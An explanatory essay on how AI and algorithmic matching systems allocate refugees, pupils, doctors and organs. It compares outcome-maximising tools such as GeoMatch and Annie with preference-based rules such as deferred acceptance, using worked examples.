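# Choosing the objective when AI allocates people to places or programs

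## What an allocation system decides, and where its objective enters

An allocation system assigns people to places with limited room. The people may be refugee families, pupils, newly qualified doctors or patients waiting for a transplant, and the places are towns, schools, training posts or donated organs. Prices, which settle who gets what in an ordinary market, mostly play no part here, sometimes because the law forbids them. In the US, for example, buying or selling a human organ for transplantation is a federal crime, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of US transplant law. The system therefore needs a rule for assigning people, and the rule needs an objective, meaning the quantity or standard used to judge one assignment better than another.

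Computers have long carried out such rules. A 1984 US law created a national computerised system for matching organs to patients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation*. Machine learning models can now use past records to predict how a person would fare in each available place. In outcome-based matching, a planner uses these predictions to assign people so that the predicted outcome is maximised. The main alternative, preference-based matching, assigns people according to the rankings of places they submit.

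### Four settings

Governments that admit refugees often decide where they will first live. In the United States, according to *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), nine resettlement agencies took turns each week to pick families from a common pool. They then placed the families largely by hand, checking whether a local office had housing and school places and could support the family's language, a large household or a serious illness. The programme is now far smaller. The government suspended admissions, with exceptions, in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Refugee Admissions Program in FY2025 and FY2026* (2026) counted 7,730 arrivals in the nine months to June 2026, under a ceiling of 17,500. The ceiling for fiscal 2027 is the same, according to the resettlement agency Global Refuge. In Switzerland, the State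 Secretariat for Migration allocates asylum seekers among 26 cantons. The *Asylum Act of 26 June 1998* requires it to consider the interests of both the cantons and the asylum seekers, but an asylum seeker can contest the decision only because it splits a family.

School choice gives families more say. In New York City they list programmes in order of preference, and each programme has a fixed number of seats. When too many children apply, places go in order of priority, which is set by rules rather than by applicants' wishes. Every applicant in a programme's first priority group gets an offer before anyone in the next group. Most programmes use random numbers to order children within a group, while other programmes rank them by school records or auditions. The New York City Department of Education's *The Match* advises families to list programmes in their true order of preference, since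 "there is no better strategy".

In the residency match, which places new doctors in US hospitals for training, both sides submit rankings and no authority judges which doctor should train where. The non-profit National Resident Matching Program (NRMP, 2026) reported 48,050 applicants with ranking lists that year and 44,344 positions in 6,809 programme tracks. The match uses a form of deferred acceptance, a procedure devised by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley in which places hold applicants provisionally until no one is left to apply. According to NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm*, the computer first tries each applicant at the programme they like best. A full programme keeps the applicants it ranks highest and "bumps" the one it ranks lowest, who then tries the next programme on their own list. The provisional matches become binding once every applicant has either a place or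 no programmes left to try.

More than 100,000 people were on the US organ waiting list in May 2025, while 41,119 transplants from deceased donors took place in 2024, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. For each donated organ, a computer screens out incompatible patients and ranks the rest; the patients do not rank anything themselves. The top-ranked patient's hospital programme generally has an hour to accept provisionally or refuse before the offer moves down the list. Committees of professionals, patients and donor families develop the ranking policy, which differs by organ. *How we match organs*, by UNOS, the non-profit that long ran the system alone, lists waiting time and survival benefit among the factors for kidneys. For livers, it lists medical urgency, distance and whether the patient is a child.

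### The parts of an AI allocation system

The Swiss Secretariat tested a recommendation tool called GeoMatch on real placements from 2020 to 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in enough detail to examine the parts of such a system separately.

The system first used a separate model for each canton to estimate what share of the first three years a refugee would spend in work there. The models used age, gender, marital status, nationality, native language, the number of people in the case (usually a family) and the date of arrival. They did not use education or past jobs, because the Swiss register does not record them. Employment is a proxy outcome, something measurable used in place of the wider outcome that is really wanted. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven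 Decisions* (2026) explains that in the United States few outcomes that bear on welfare are easy to track in the short run, so many agencies record whether a refugee has a job after 90 days.

A prediction alone does not allocate anyone. The New York City Department of Education's *Chances of an Offer* describes how the school system uses forecasts only to tell families whether their chance of an offer from each high school programme is low, medium or high. The forecasts may change which programmes families apply to, but they don't give any child a stronger claim to a seat.

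The objective gives a forecast that power, but "maximise employment" does not yet specify one. Somebody must choose which kind of employment to count, when to measure it, and how to combine the outcomes of family members who will move together. The Swiss Secretariat chose months worked over three years and asked for the average across the adults in each case. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, the proposal on which GeoMatch is based, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) preferred the probability that at least one family member finds work. Ahani and colleagues mainly used the sum across family members.

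These choices can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a couple's chances of finding work are 60% and 10% in one town, and 40% and 35% in another. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one partner finds a job is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 64% in the first town and 1 − (0.6 × 0.65) = 61% in the second. But the average chance is higher in the second town, at 37.5% compared with 35% in the first. The sum ranks the towns in the same order as the average for this couple, but across families it gives a household with four workers more weight than a single person, which the average does not.

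Constraints are the conditions that every assignment must meet, whatever the objective. An assignment that meets them all is feasible. The Swiss system had to send cases to cantons in proportion to population while also balancing each of several nationality groups across cantons. The State Secretariat for Migration's *Cantonal allocations of persons with protection status S since 12th March 2022* (2025), a fact sheet on people with temporary protection, lists exact shares, including 17.91% for Zurich and 0.19% for Appenzell Innerrhoden.

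In the mathematical form that Ahani and colleagues use, the objective and the constraints occupy separate lines. Let z(i, l) equal 1 if family i goes to place l and 0 if it does not, and let v(i, l) be the value of that match. The system then has to

maximise the sum of v(i, l) × z(i, l) over all families and places,

subject to three kinds of condition: each family goes to at most one place, each place's services stay within their upper and lower limits, and no family goes to a place that cannot support it. All the disagreement about what an allocation is for can hide inside v.

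The decision to treat something as part of v or as a constraint can also obscure the choice of objective. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) keeps refugee welfare, measured by employment, as the objective and adds fairness as a constraint (roughly, that similar families should get similar treatment), then examines how much the constraint reduces welfare. *Priority Blockers* (2026), working with data on 329 refugee families and 20 US localities, uses predicted employment scores to set families' priority at each locality rather than as part of the objective. It also takes simulated family preferences into account.

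Optimisation is the search for the feasible assignment with the best score. It needs a computer because even twenty families can be assigned to twenty places, one family to each, in more than two quintillion ways. Swiss cases arrive one by one, and officers must place each before they know who comes next, so GeoMatch simulated the likely future caseload and recommended the canton that least disturbed the slots later families would probably need. A family might therefore not get its own best canton if placing it elsewhere improved the total score.

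The last step is human sign-off. Swiss placement officers could override any recommendation and followed 97% of those they saw. In organ allocation, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that officials regularly bypass the ranking. In one case, a matching kidney for Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old at the top of the list, went to a man 3,557 places further down. When officials bypass the ranking, the objective written into the software no longer determines who gets the organ.

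### One set of forecasts, three assignments

*Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2020) reduces the problem to people, places with capacities, a score for each person in each place, and each person's ranking of the places. An invented example with three families and three towns, each with one slot, shows how the objective affects who goes where. Each percentage is a family's chance of finding work in that town, and the brackets show how the family ranks it.

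| Family | Town X | Town Y | Town Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (2nd choice) | 50% (1st choice) | 20% (3rd choice) |
| B | 70% (2nd choice) | 30% (3rd choice) | 40% (1st choice) |
| C | 33% (1st choice) | 38% (2nd choice) | 25% (3rd choice) |

Six assignments are possible. Three different objectives pick three of them.

| Objective | A goes to | B goes to | C goes to | Average chance of work | Lowest chance |
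|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total employment | Y | X | Z | 48.3% | 25% |
| Highest minimum chance | X | Z | Y | 46% | 38% |
| First choices for all | Y | Z | X | 41% | 33% |

The families and towns are the same in every row. Maximising total employment sends B to X, where its chance of finding work is 70%, and leaves C with its last choice and its worst prospects. Raising the minimum chance instead lowers average employment by 2.3 points. A and C both become more likely to find work, while B's chance falls from 70% to 40%, though B now gets its first choice, Z. Whether that is a loss to B depends on why it ranked Z first. It may have cousins there, or it may have heard a false rumour about the rents, and the table doesn't show which.

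Many of the field's terms describe complaints that someone could make about one of these rows. An assignment is Pareto efficient if no change can suit one person better without suiting another worse. The highest-total assignment is not Pareto efficient by the families' own rankings, because B and C would both like to swap towns and the swap would leave A where it is. It is Pareto efficient by their chances of work, because any change that helped one family and hurt none would raise the total, which is already the highest possible.

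Suppose also that town X gives priority to families with relatives nearby, and C has them while B does not. C then has justified envy, meaning it wants a place that went to a family with lower priority for it. A stable assignment contains no justified envy and leaves no wanted place empty. Under a strategy-proof rule, C can safely list X first if X is its true first choice, even though B might end up there, because nobody can get a better place by misreporting their preferences.

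A planner who cares about both jobs and families' preferences can combine them in two ways. One is to set a floor, a minimum average outcome that must be met before preferences are followed. In this example, a floor of 45% rules out giving every family its first choice. The other is to use a weighted score, which multiplies each aim by a number representing its importance and adds the results. If granting a first choice counts for more than 11 percentage points of one family's chance of work, the first-choices assignment scores higher; if it counts for less, the highest-total assignment does. The planner still has to decide how much a first choice should count.

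The table also treats the percentages as known, but in practice they are estimates. Researchers often judge an algorithm by a backtest, which uses past records to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved if officials had used it. Backtests are prone to the winner's curse, the overestimate that arises when a system chooses options because their estimated value is high. B went to X because of a forecast of 70%. If a few lucky families in the old records had raised that figure from a true 50%, the optimiser would have favoured the placement because of the error, and the predicted average would have been too high.

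### Four positions

People who work on these systems broadly hold four views of what the objective should be. Some would maximise a measured outcome such as employment or survival, some would follow people's own preferences, some would give places by need, waiting time or lottery, and some would combine these aims using minimum requirements and weights. They disagree about facts, such as whether predicted gains appear once a system is in use, whether having a job after 90 days or a family's own ranking better predicts how the family will fare, and how applicants and institutions change their behaviour once they know the rule. They also disagree about who has the right to choose the objective for people who must live with the result.

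## The case for maximising a measured outcome

GeoMatch and Annie Moore, the best-known tools for placing refugees, are based on the observation that the same person can do well in one town and badly in another. The Immigration Policy Lab, the group at Stanford and ETH Zurich behind GeoMatch, asks readers to imagine two schoolmates from one Iraqi town who went into similar trades. Placement staff send one to Fort Lauderdale, where he gets a construction job and picks up English from his crew, and the other to Denver, where he spends a year out of work before he finds a job washing dishes.

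Studies of real placements support the general point. In *Policies for Refugee Integration*, Hainmueller (2026) reviewed 181 publications and concluded that placement decisions can have lasting effects and that the available cost evidence favours better placement, among other policies. Hainmueller helped invent GeoMatch, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He notes that most of the evidence comes from Northern and Western Europe and may not transfer elsewhere.

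Officials have had little evidence to guide them when they decide where to place refugees. At a workshop the lab held in Washington, placement officers debated whether refugees do best in cities, mid-sized towns or rural areas, with only anecdotes as evidence. At HIAS, the US resettlement agency for which Annie was built, staff had to remember which languages, nationalities and family types each of some twenty local offices could support. Ahani and colleagues counted 38 breaches of these requirements in the agency's 2017 placements, 26 of them involving language.

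Records of refugees' employment already exist in the 90-day reports of US agencies and in the Swiss register, which follows people for years. A tool built on those records needs no new survey and no change to the quotas, which is why Hainmueller expected "dramatic improvements at almost no cost". In their 2018 proposal, Bansak and colleagues called schemes based on where refugees want to live appealing in theory, but pointed out that nobody collects systematic data on those preferences.

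This argument is mainly about what a government can do soon. It gives a reason why employment is available as an objective, but whether employment is a good objective is a separate question. The builders argue that it is, because work gives refugees an income, language practice and contact with local people. They also leave the choice of objective open. *GeoMatch*, the Global Compact on Refugees' profile of the project, describes how the lab looks for outcomes that a country already records and then asks its partners which of them count as success.

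### From past records to a placement

GeoMatch starts with records of past refugees' characteristics, where officials sent them and whether they found work. It fits a separate model for each location, so the same trait can matter more in one place than in another. In Switzerland, for instance, French-speaking African refugees gain more from their French in a French-speaking canton than in a German-speaking one. When a new family arrives, the software uses these models to predict each working-age member's chance of finding work in each location.

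This approach is harder to apply to small offices because they have little data. The first version of Annie was trained on data from 2,486 past refugees, and only seven of HIAS's twenty local offices had received at least 200 of them. Ahani and colleagues modelled those seven separately and pooled the other thirteen, so a refugee's employment score was the same for all thirteen.

Each past refugee went to only one place, so most of the predictions are about outcomes that nobody observed. They are trustworthy only if officials did not choose places based on traits missing from the records. If officers had sent the most outgoing people to Denver, for example, the effect of their personalities would appear in the Denver model as an effect of the city. Bansak and colleagues argue that the condition holds in both countries they studied. Switzerland assigned people more or less at random within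 its quotas, and US officers placed families before arrival, without interviewing them, using information that the researchers could also see.

The next step turns individual predictions into one score for the family. With p(m, l) for the chance that member m finds work in place l, the 2018 score, the chance that at least one of n members works, is

v(i, l) = 1 − [1 − p(1, l)] × [1 − p(2, l)] × … × [1 − p(n, l)].

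The formula affects how much each person's prospects count. For the couple whose chances are 60% and 10%, the score would rise by nine points if a different town raised the stronger partner's chance by ten points, but by only four if it raised the weaker partner's chance by the same amount. An average over the two adults, the measure used in the Swiss trial, would rise by five points in either case.

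Critics of the Dutch version of GeoMatch have noticed this kind of effect. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, the system focuses on the family member who seems most likely to find work, usually the man. A formula that looks like a technical detail can produce this result without anyone intending it, so choosing the formula is part of choosing the objective.

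An optimiser then searches for the assignment with the highest total score, under the constraints described earlier. US agencies count capacity in people, so a family of size s(i) takes up s(i) slots. The optimiser accounts only for what the score includes. When Ahani and colleagues ran theirs on HIAS's 2017 cases, it placed many single people in three offices with good job prospects and larger families in the others. The researchers thought the agency might find this unfair, so they added a constraint on the average family size at each office. This lowered predicted employment, but most of the gain remained unless the constraint was very tight.

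The Utrecht researchers have a deeper objection, that the method sends people with poor prospects to places with poor prospects. For example, one refugee might have a 70% chance of work in a strong town and 40% in a weak one, while another has 30% and 20%. If each town has one slot, sending the first refugee to the strong town gives an expected 0.9 jobs, and the reverse gives 0.7. The second refugee goes to the weak town because this lowers that person's chance of work by only ten percentage points, compared with 30 for the first.

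The builders reply that predicted employment rose at every level of the distribution in their backtests, from the people least likely to find work to those most likely. Ahani and colleagues go further and infer that every refugee's chances increase, which doesn't follow. If one person's chance rises from 20% to 60% while another's falls from 50% to 30%, the lower of the two chances has risen from 20% to 30% and the higher from 50% to 60%, but the second person has lost 20 percentage points.

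### Placing a family before the next one arrives

The calculation so far assumes all the families are known in advance, but officers must place each family before later ones arrive and cannot move it afterwards. Sending each family to the best place that still has room, which computer scientists call a greedy method, wastes slots that later families could have used better.

Suppose town X has one slot left and town Y has plenty. Today's refugee has a 50% chance of finding work in X and 45% in Y. Next week's will have a 60% chance in X and 20% in Y. A greedy method, which places each refugee where their own chance is highest, fills X today. Today's refugee gains five percentage points, and next week's loses 40. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, found this pattern in HIAS's records: many cases had the same best location, but some gained far more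 from it than others. They weighted each slot by its value to the year's arrivals and calculated that, by the time half the refugees had arrived, greedy placement would have left only 22% of the slots' total value in 2016 and 17% in 2019.

Two research teams solved the problem by simulating the future. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, call theirs a minimum-discord rule, and the Swiss pilot used it. It works as follows when a case arrives:

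1. Draw a random set of past cases to stand in for everyone still to come this year.
2. Solve the full assignment problem for the present case and those imagined ones, using the slots that remain.
3. Note where the present case went, and repeat with a new random draw. Bansak and Paulson used ten draws.
4. Send the case to the place that came up most often.

"Discord" here means disagreement with the assignment a planner would have chosen with full knowledge of the year's arrivals. The rule is designed to minimise the chance of disagreement, but it ignores how much a disagreement would worsen the outcome. It therefore favours a place that is narrowly the best in six draws over one that is the best by a wide margin in four.

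Ahani, Gölz and their co-authors do count the size of the loss. Their method, two-stage stochastic programming, puts a price on every slot. The price p(l) is the employment that later arrivals would be expected to lose if place l had one slot fewer. With u(i, l) for the number of people in family i expected to find work in place l, the software sends the family to the place with the highest value of

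u(i, l) − s(i) × p(l).

In the example above, the last slot in X is worth 40 points to next week's refugee, so today's refugee scores 50 − 40 = 10 in X. Today's refugee scores 45 in Y, where using a slot takes nothing away from later refugees, and so goes to Y. The software estimates what a slot in each place is worth to later refugees by sampling from the previous six months of arrivals. One calculation per sample covers every place, which makes the software fast enough for an office laptop.

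Both methods are measured against the hindsight optimum, the highest total possible with advance knowledge of the whole year's cases. On 1,175 US cases from 2016, Bansak and Paulson's rule reached 95% of it, compared with 81% for greedy placement, 69% for the agency's actual placements and 67% for random placement. On HIAS's data for 2014 to 2019, the price method reached over 98%, against under 90% for greedy-like approaches in the paper's headline comparison. In the paper's simplest test, greedy placement reached 89 to 92% each year, apart from one unusual year. The gap between 95% and 98% is weak evidence about which method is better, because the data differ. Bansak and Paulson tried both on their own cases and found them about equal.

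These percentages measure how well the software searches for the best assignment. Both teams treated the predicted employment scores as true, so an assignment could reach 98% of the optimum and still lead to less employment than expected if the predictions were wrong. Backtests of the whole approach, including the predictions, suggested employment gains of roughly 40 to 70%, while the Swiss trial measured a gain of about 10%.

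The methods also depend on a forecast of how many people will come. In fiscal 2017 the US government cut admissions partway through the year, and HIAS received 65% of the refugees for whom it had approved places. Software that relied on the announced number would have reserved good slots for families who never arrived, though it would still have reached 95% of the optimum. HIAS staff saw the cuts coming after the November 2016 election, months before the official numbers changed. The revised software, Annie 2.0, therefore lets them enter their own forecast. It also shades each possible placement green or red according to its score minus the estimated value of its slots to later families. An officer who overrides a recommendation can then see the likely loss to those families.

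### Keeping local offices evenly loaded

A year's total can look excellent even when arrivals at each location are badly spread across the weeks. Refugees from one country often arrive close together, and a model tends to send similar people to the same place. In Bansak and Paulson's simulation, the average location had nobody to settle about 18% of the time and a backlog of more than fifteen cases when it was busy. Caseworkers and interpreters can't move between cities to even this out.

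Their remedy, allocation balancing, subtracts a penalty from a place's employment score:

adjusted score = chance of work − γ × expected wait,

where the wait is the time until the local office could begin on the new case, counted in arrivals. The number γ (gamma) states how much employment the planner will give up to shorten the wait. At γ = 0.005, each extra step in the queue counts as half a percentage point of one person's chance of work. That setting cut waiting by 88% and idle time by 76%, and the total employment score fell by only 2%.

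Balancing reduces employment only slightly because many families have several places that suit them almost equally well, so a modest penalty is enough to spread them out. It also sends similar people to a wider range of places, which gives the models data to learn from when local conditions change. But the planner is no longer maximising employment alone. Somebody has to choose γ, the weight on balancing, and the data can only show how much employment each choice would give up.

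Before GeoMatch displayed recent placements, staff at one US agency tracked them in a private spreadsheet beside the software to avoid overloading any one office, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*. The GeoMatch team added the information to the screen when they learned of this. A later design avoids assuming that this year's arrivals will resemble last year's. In *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement*, Bansak, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the share of cases with family or friends near one office, who must go there, rose by 55% in a year. Their method estimates how valuable each slot is as the current year unfolds and lowers a place's score according to its current backlog. In tests on an agency's records, it did better than the version that relies on past years, but the agency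 had yet to try it on live cases.

### Training and housing: predicting an effect

The same approach can allocate places on a training course or in supported housing, but there a planner can easily predict the wrong thing. Suppose a job centre has one place on a course and two people who could take it.

| Person | Chance of work with the course | Chance of work without it | Effect of the course |
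|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

A planner who picks the person with the best predicted outcome on the course will choose A, who would probably have found work anyway. The two chances then add up to 80 + 20 = 100 points, compared with 78 + 40 = 118 if B takes the course. The planner should therefore compare effects, where the effect is the difference between a person's expected outcome with the programme and without it. Each person's chance without help is the same whoever gets a place, so the assignment with the largest total effect also has the most people expected to be in work.

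The refugee tools avoid this mistake because they place every family somewhere and compare each family's prospects across all the places open to it. A family with excellent prospects everywhere therefore gets no special priority for the best town.

A homelessness agency faces the job centre's problem with higher stakes. It might have one subsidised flat and want as few households as possible to become homeless again. Suppose the flat would cut household C's chance of returning to homelessness from 70% to 60%, and household D's from 40% to 10%. A rule that serves the household at greatest risk gives the flat to C, while one that maximises the effect gives it to D and prevents three times as much homelessness on average. Many people would still say C has the stronger claim, and better predictions won't change their minds because they reject the objective.

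Effects are also harder to estimate in these settings than in refugee placement. A caseworker who meets job seekers in person may steer the most motivated towards a course, and past records will then make the course look better than it is. Researchers need a randomised trial, or records detailed enough to capture what the caseworker noticed.

Training and subsidised-job schemes in Europe have often had moderate or even negative effects, which is a reason to find out whom they help. But even good estimates may not change caseworkers' decisions. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes an experiment in which Swiss caseworkers received predictions of which programme would most help each job seeker. They largely ignored the predictions, and their choices did not change. The Swiss officers who placed refugees, by contrast, followed nearly all the recommendations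 they saw, perhaps because they knew little about each family and had no strong view of their own.

### Where agencies have used the tools

HIAS began using Annie in May 2018 (the later paper gives 2017) and then adopted the version that plans for future arrivals. HIAS handled about 5% of refugees in the US system at the time.

GeoMatch's first government user was in Switzerland, in the trial already described. In the United States, the Immigration Policy Lab had worked with Global Refuge, then called the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, since before 2018, but the pandemic and earlier cuts to admissions halted development for two years. The agency started using the tool in April 2023. According to the lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, that first version sped up the paperwork and balanced cases across offices, and an update was to add recommendations based on employment.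 Staff praised the time it saved. The Global Compact on Refugees reports that GeoMatch generated recommendations for at least 1,600 refugees, but this is weak evidence that outcome-based matching had become established in the United States, because those recommendations may not have been based on employment.

The lab had also begun early work with three other large US agencies, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Open Question*. The government suspended resettlement in January 2025, then cancelled more than 10,000 flights and ended its contracts with the agencies, according to *How have the Trump administration's policies impacted refugees?* by the International Rescue Committee, one of those agencies. The United States had admitted 84,994 refugees in fiscal 2016, almost five times the present annual ceiling.

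Fewer arrivals also weaken the case for software that plans a year ahead, because an agency with few cases and places to spare has little need to do so. In 2018, the unusual year in HIAS's data, refugees filled only 48% of the available places. Greedy placement reached 99% of the optimum, as good as the price method, because the best towns never filled up. An agency that cut its capacity in line with arrivals would face the old scarcity again. Predictions of who fits where would be useful in either case.

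The work has since shifted towards Europe. Stanford Impact Labs lists current pilots with the Dutch and Swiss governments and describes work with a US agency in the past tense. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register still listed GeoMatch as "in development" in August 2024. The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers has been testing it on people who have been granted the right to stay, and the Utrecht researchers report that the agency intends to roll it out widely, which could mean thousands of placements a year. The researchers want the agency to stop until outsiders can audit the system, partly because it uses nationality and ethnicity to predict who will find work.

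## The case for following people's own preferences

GeoMatch and Annie do not use a family's own preferences when they recommend a town. Economists who design allocation rules, a field called market design, think this wastes the best information available. A refugee may know that her cousin in Bern can get her a job in a bakery, or that cold air makes her son's asthma worse. The Swiss register records neither fact, so a model trained on it can't use them. A family's ranking of towns also reflects things that an employment score leaves out. Two towns with equal chances of work get equal scores, even if the refugee's sister lives in one of them.

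This argument depends on families wanting different things. If they all ranked the towns identically, their rankings wouldn't help decide which family should go where. The best evidence from refugees comes from *Optimizing Sponsored Humanitarian Parole* (Farajzadeh, Killea and colleagues, 2023), which reports rankings of US cities by more than 85 Ukrainian families. The lists varied widely. Los Angeles was the top choice, while Sacramento, in the same state and with a well-known Ukrainian community, came much lower. An official guessing from nationality alone might well have chosen Sacramento. But varied lists don't prove that families had useful private knowledge, because some may have ranked cities mainly by how famous they were.

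Choice may also matter apart from any information it reveals. People can reasonably want a say in where they live even if an official would have picked the same town. *Re:Match* (Smith, Celeste and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of a German placement pilot, includes an account from an official in the small town of Rottenburg am Neckar. She described buses of refugees who arrived, saw the place and almost wanted to turn round. Those who came through the pilot had been part of the decision, and she found their attitude completely different. This is one official's impression, but it fits the common view that people accept a result more readily when they helped decide it.

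Both arguments fail if people have a reason to lie on the form. When families list a town they think they can get instead of the one they want, the planner doesn't learn their real preferences. Market designers therefore look for rules under which people don't lose out by answering honestly.

### Deferred acceptance, step by step

The rule they recommend most often is deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Suppose three students want places at three schools with one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank the schools a, b, c, and student 3 ranks them b, a, c. School a's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and school b's is 2, 3, 1. School c's order makes no difference, because only one student applies there.

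| Round | Applications | Held at a | Held at b | Held at c | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to a, 3 to b | 1 | 3 | nobody | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to b | 1 | 2 | nobody | 3 |
| 3 | 3 to a | 1 | 2 | nobody | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to c | 1 | 2 | 3 | nobody |

In the second round, student 3 loses the seat that school b was holding for them, because student 2 has higher priority there. Student 1 ends up at a, student 2 at b and student 3 at c.

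The result is stable. Student 2 would rather be at a, but student 1 has higher priority there. Student 3 would rather be at a or b, but the student assigned to each has higher priority there. Many problems have several stable assignments, and when students do the applying, deferred acceptance finds the one that every student likes at least as much as any other stable one.

It is also strategy-proof for the students. Student 2 lost nothing by applying to school a first, because after being rejected there, student 2 could still apply to b and displace student 3, just as if b had been first on the list. This protection depends on students being able to list as many schools as they like. If the form allows only five, a family that lists five popular schools may get none of them.

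### What happens when offers are final

Until 2005, Boston's public schools used a different rule, known as the Boston mechanism or immediate acceptance. Each school begins by considering only the students who listed it first, and gives them seats in priority order, which are final. Schools with room left then consider the students who listed them second, and so on down the lists.

With the same three students and truthful lists, school a admits student 1 and school b admits student 3. Student 2 has the highest priority at b but listed it second, so b is already full and student 2 ends up at c. If student 2 had listed b first, b would have admitted student 2 instead of student 3. Student 2 therefore gains by lying, and student 3, who was honest, gets a last choice instead of a first.

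In its school guide, Boston told parents they would have a better chance of their "first choice" if they considered less popular schools. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and two colleagues advised the city to replace its school assignment rule, partly because some parents knew how to choose strategically under it and others did not, as they describe in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006). The superintendent accepted the argument and told the school committee that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field". In July 2005 the committee voted for deferred acceptance.

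The old Boston rule appealed to officials, who could announce that most children had got their first choice. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues applied both rules to the elementary school lists from 2001–02, the Boston rule gave 77.9% of children the school at the top of their list, compared with 73.7% under deferred acceptance. But parents had written those lists for the Boston rule, so some of the "first choices" were probably schools they had settled for. The share of people who get their listed first choice is a poor measure of success under any rule that gives them a reason to list something other than their true favorite.

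### When two students would like to swap

Deferred acceptance protects priorities, but it can leave students with places they would rather trade. Suppose the example is unchanged except that student 1 now ranks b first and a second. Student 1 applies to b, loses to student 3 and moves to a, displacing student 2. Student 2 then applies to b and displaces student 3, who ends up at c. The final assignment is the same as before, but now student 1, at a, and student 2, at b, would each prefer the other's place.

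They would both gain from a swap that left student 3 at c, so the assignment, though stable, is not Pareto efficient. Deferred acceptance rules out the swap because student 3 has higher priority at b than student 1 and so would have justified envy of student 1.

Top trading cycles, a method that Shapley and the economist Herbert Scarf described in 1974, is by contrast Pareto efficient but can leave justified envy. It is also strategy-proof. Every student points to their favourite school, and every school points to the student with the highest priority there. In this example, student 1 points to b, b points to student 2, student 2 points to a, and a points back to student 1. This forms a loop, and each student in it gets the school they point to, so student 1 gets b and student 2 gets a. The method then removes them and repeats the process with whoever is left, so student 3 gets c.

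The choice between the methods depends on the purpose of a priority. If it is only a way to decide who gets a scarce seat, two families who want to trade have a good case for being allowed to. If it is an entitlement, student 3 has a complaint when someone with lower priority at b gets in, even though student 3 could not have gotten a seat there anyway.

In 2003, a community taskforce in Boston recommended assigning children to schools by top trading cycles, but the superintendent preferred deferred acceptance. One reason was that children have priority at a sibling's school so that siblings can be together, and he doubted that families should be able to trade this priority away. The two methods gave similar results on the 2001–02 elementary school lists. Top trading cycles gave 74.1% of children their top listed school, less than half a percentage point more than deferred acceptance.

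An authority that follows people's preferences still has a lot to decide. Boston gave priority to siblings, and for half the seats at most schools it also favoured children who lived within walking distance. Those rules determined who got into the popular schools as much as parents' stated preferences did.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. A family that slightly prefers b to c submits the same list as one for which c would be a disaster. Neither method accounts for this difference, and asking families to score their own need would give them a reason to exaggerate.

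### Doctors, hospitals and the side that applies

In Boston only the families had preferences, because the city set the schools' priorities. In the US residency match the hospitals have preferences too, so one stable assignment can be better for the doctors and another better for the hospitals. The designers of the procedure have to choose between them.

In general, deferred acceptance finds the stable assignment that is best for the side that proposes. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have one post each. Dr Khan prefers North and Dr Lee prefers South, but North prefers Lee and South prefers Khan. If the doctors apply, each hospital has only one applicant and accepts, so both doctors get their first choice. If the hospitals make the offers, North asks Lee and South asks Khan. Each doctor has only one offer and takes it, so both hospitals get their first choice. Both assignments are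 stable, because any doctor who wants to move wants a hospital that prefers the doctor it already has.

The side that proposes can also safely report its true preferences, but the other side may not be able to. When the hospitals make the offers, Khan can gain by leaving South off the list. South then makes its offer to Lee, who gives up North's offer to accept it, and North offers its free post to Khan.

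The original residency clearinghouse, which began about a decade before Gale and Shapley's paper, always produced the assignment that would result from hospitals making the offers. In the 1990s Alvin Roth, who later helped advise Boston, and Elliott Peranson redesigned it so that applicants propose. Under the new version, applicants can't gain by misstating their preferences, at least in the simple model, which leaves out couples who want jobs near each other. Hospitals sometimes still can. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues cite a proof that no stable rule is strategy-proof for institutions that each take several people.

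The redesign was therefore also a decision about whose preferences come first. The effect of that decision depends on how many stable assignments exist. If there is only one, the procedure reaches it whichever side proposes.

### The British search for more first choices

New doctors in the UK spend their first two years in the Foundation Programme, which assigns them to one of 18 foundation schools. These are regional groups of hospitals, some covering a whole UK country. Until 2023, the programme ranked applicants by their medical school results and their score on a situational judgement test, an exam about how to behave at work. The highest scorers got first choice of school.

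Many applicants disliked this system. A consultation on replacing it drew over 14,500 responses, according to *The Outcome* from UKFPO, the office that runs the programme. Two-thirds favoured the change, and 85% agreed that the test could be very stressful. The British Medical Association and the Medical Schools Council also backed the new method.

Since 2024, a computer has given each applicant a random rank. UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* describes an algorithm that goes through the applicants twice in rank order. On the first pass, it gives each applicant their first choice unless that school is full. On the second pass, it gives each remaining applicant the highest school on their list that still has room. The stated aim is to give as many people as possible their first choice.

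In the earlier example, suppose applicants 1, 2 and 3 are ranked in that order and submit the original three lists. A single pass, with each applicant taking the best place left, gives a to 1, b to 2 and c to 3, so only applicant 1 gets a first choice. If we add a second pass, applicant 1 gets a, the computer skips applicant 2, and applicant 3 gets b. Two people now have their first choice, but applicant 2 gets c, their last choice, instead of b, their second.

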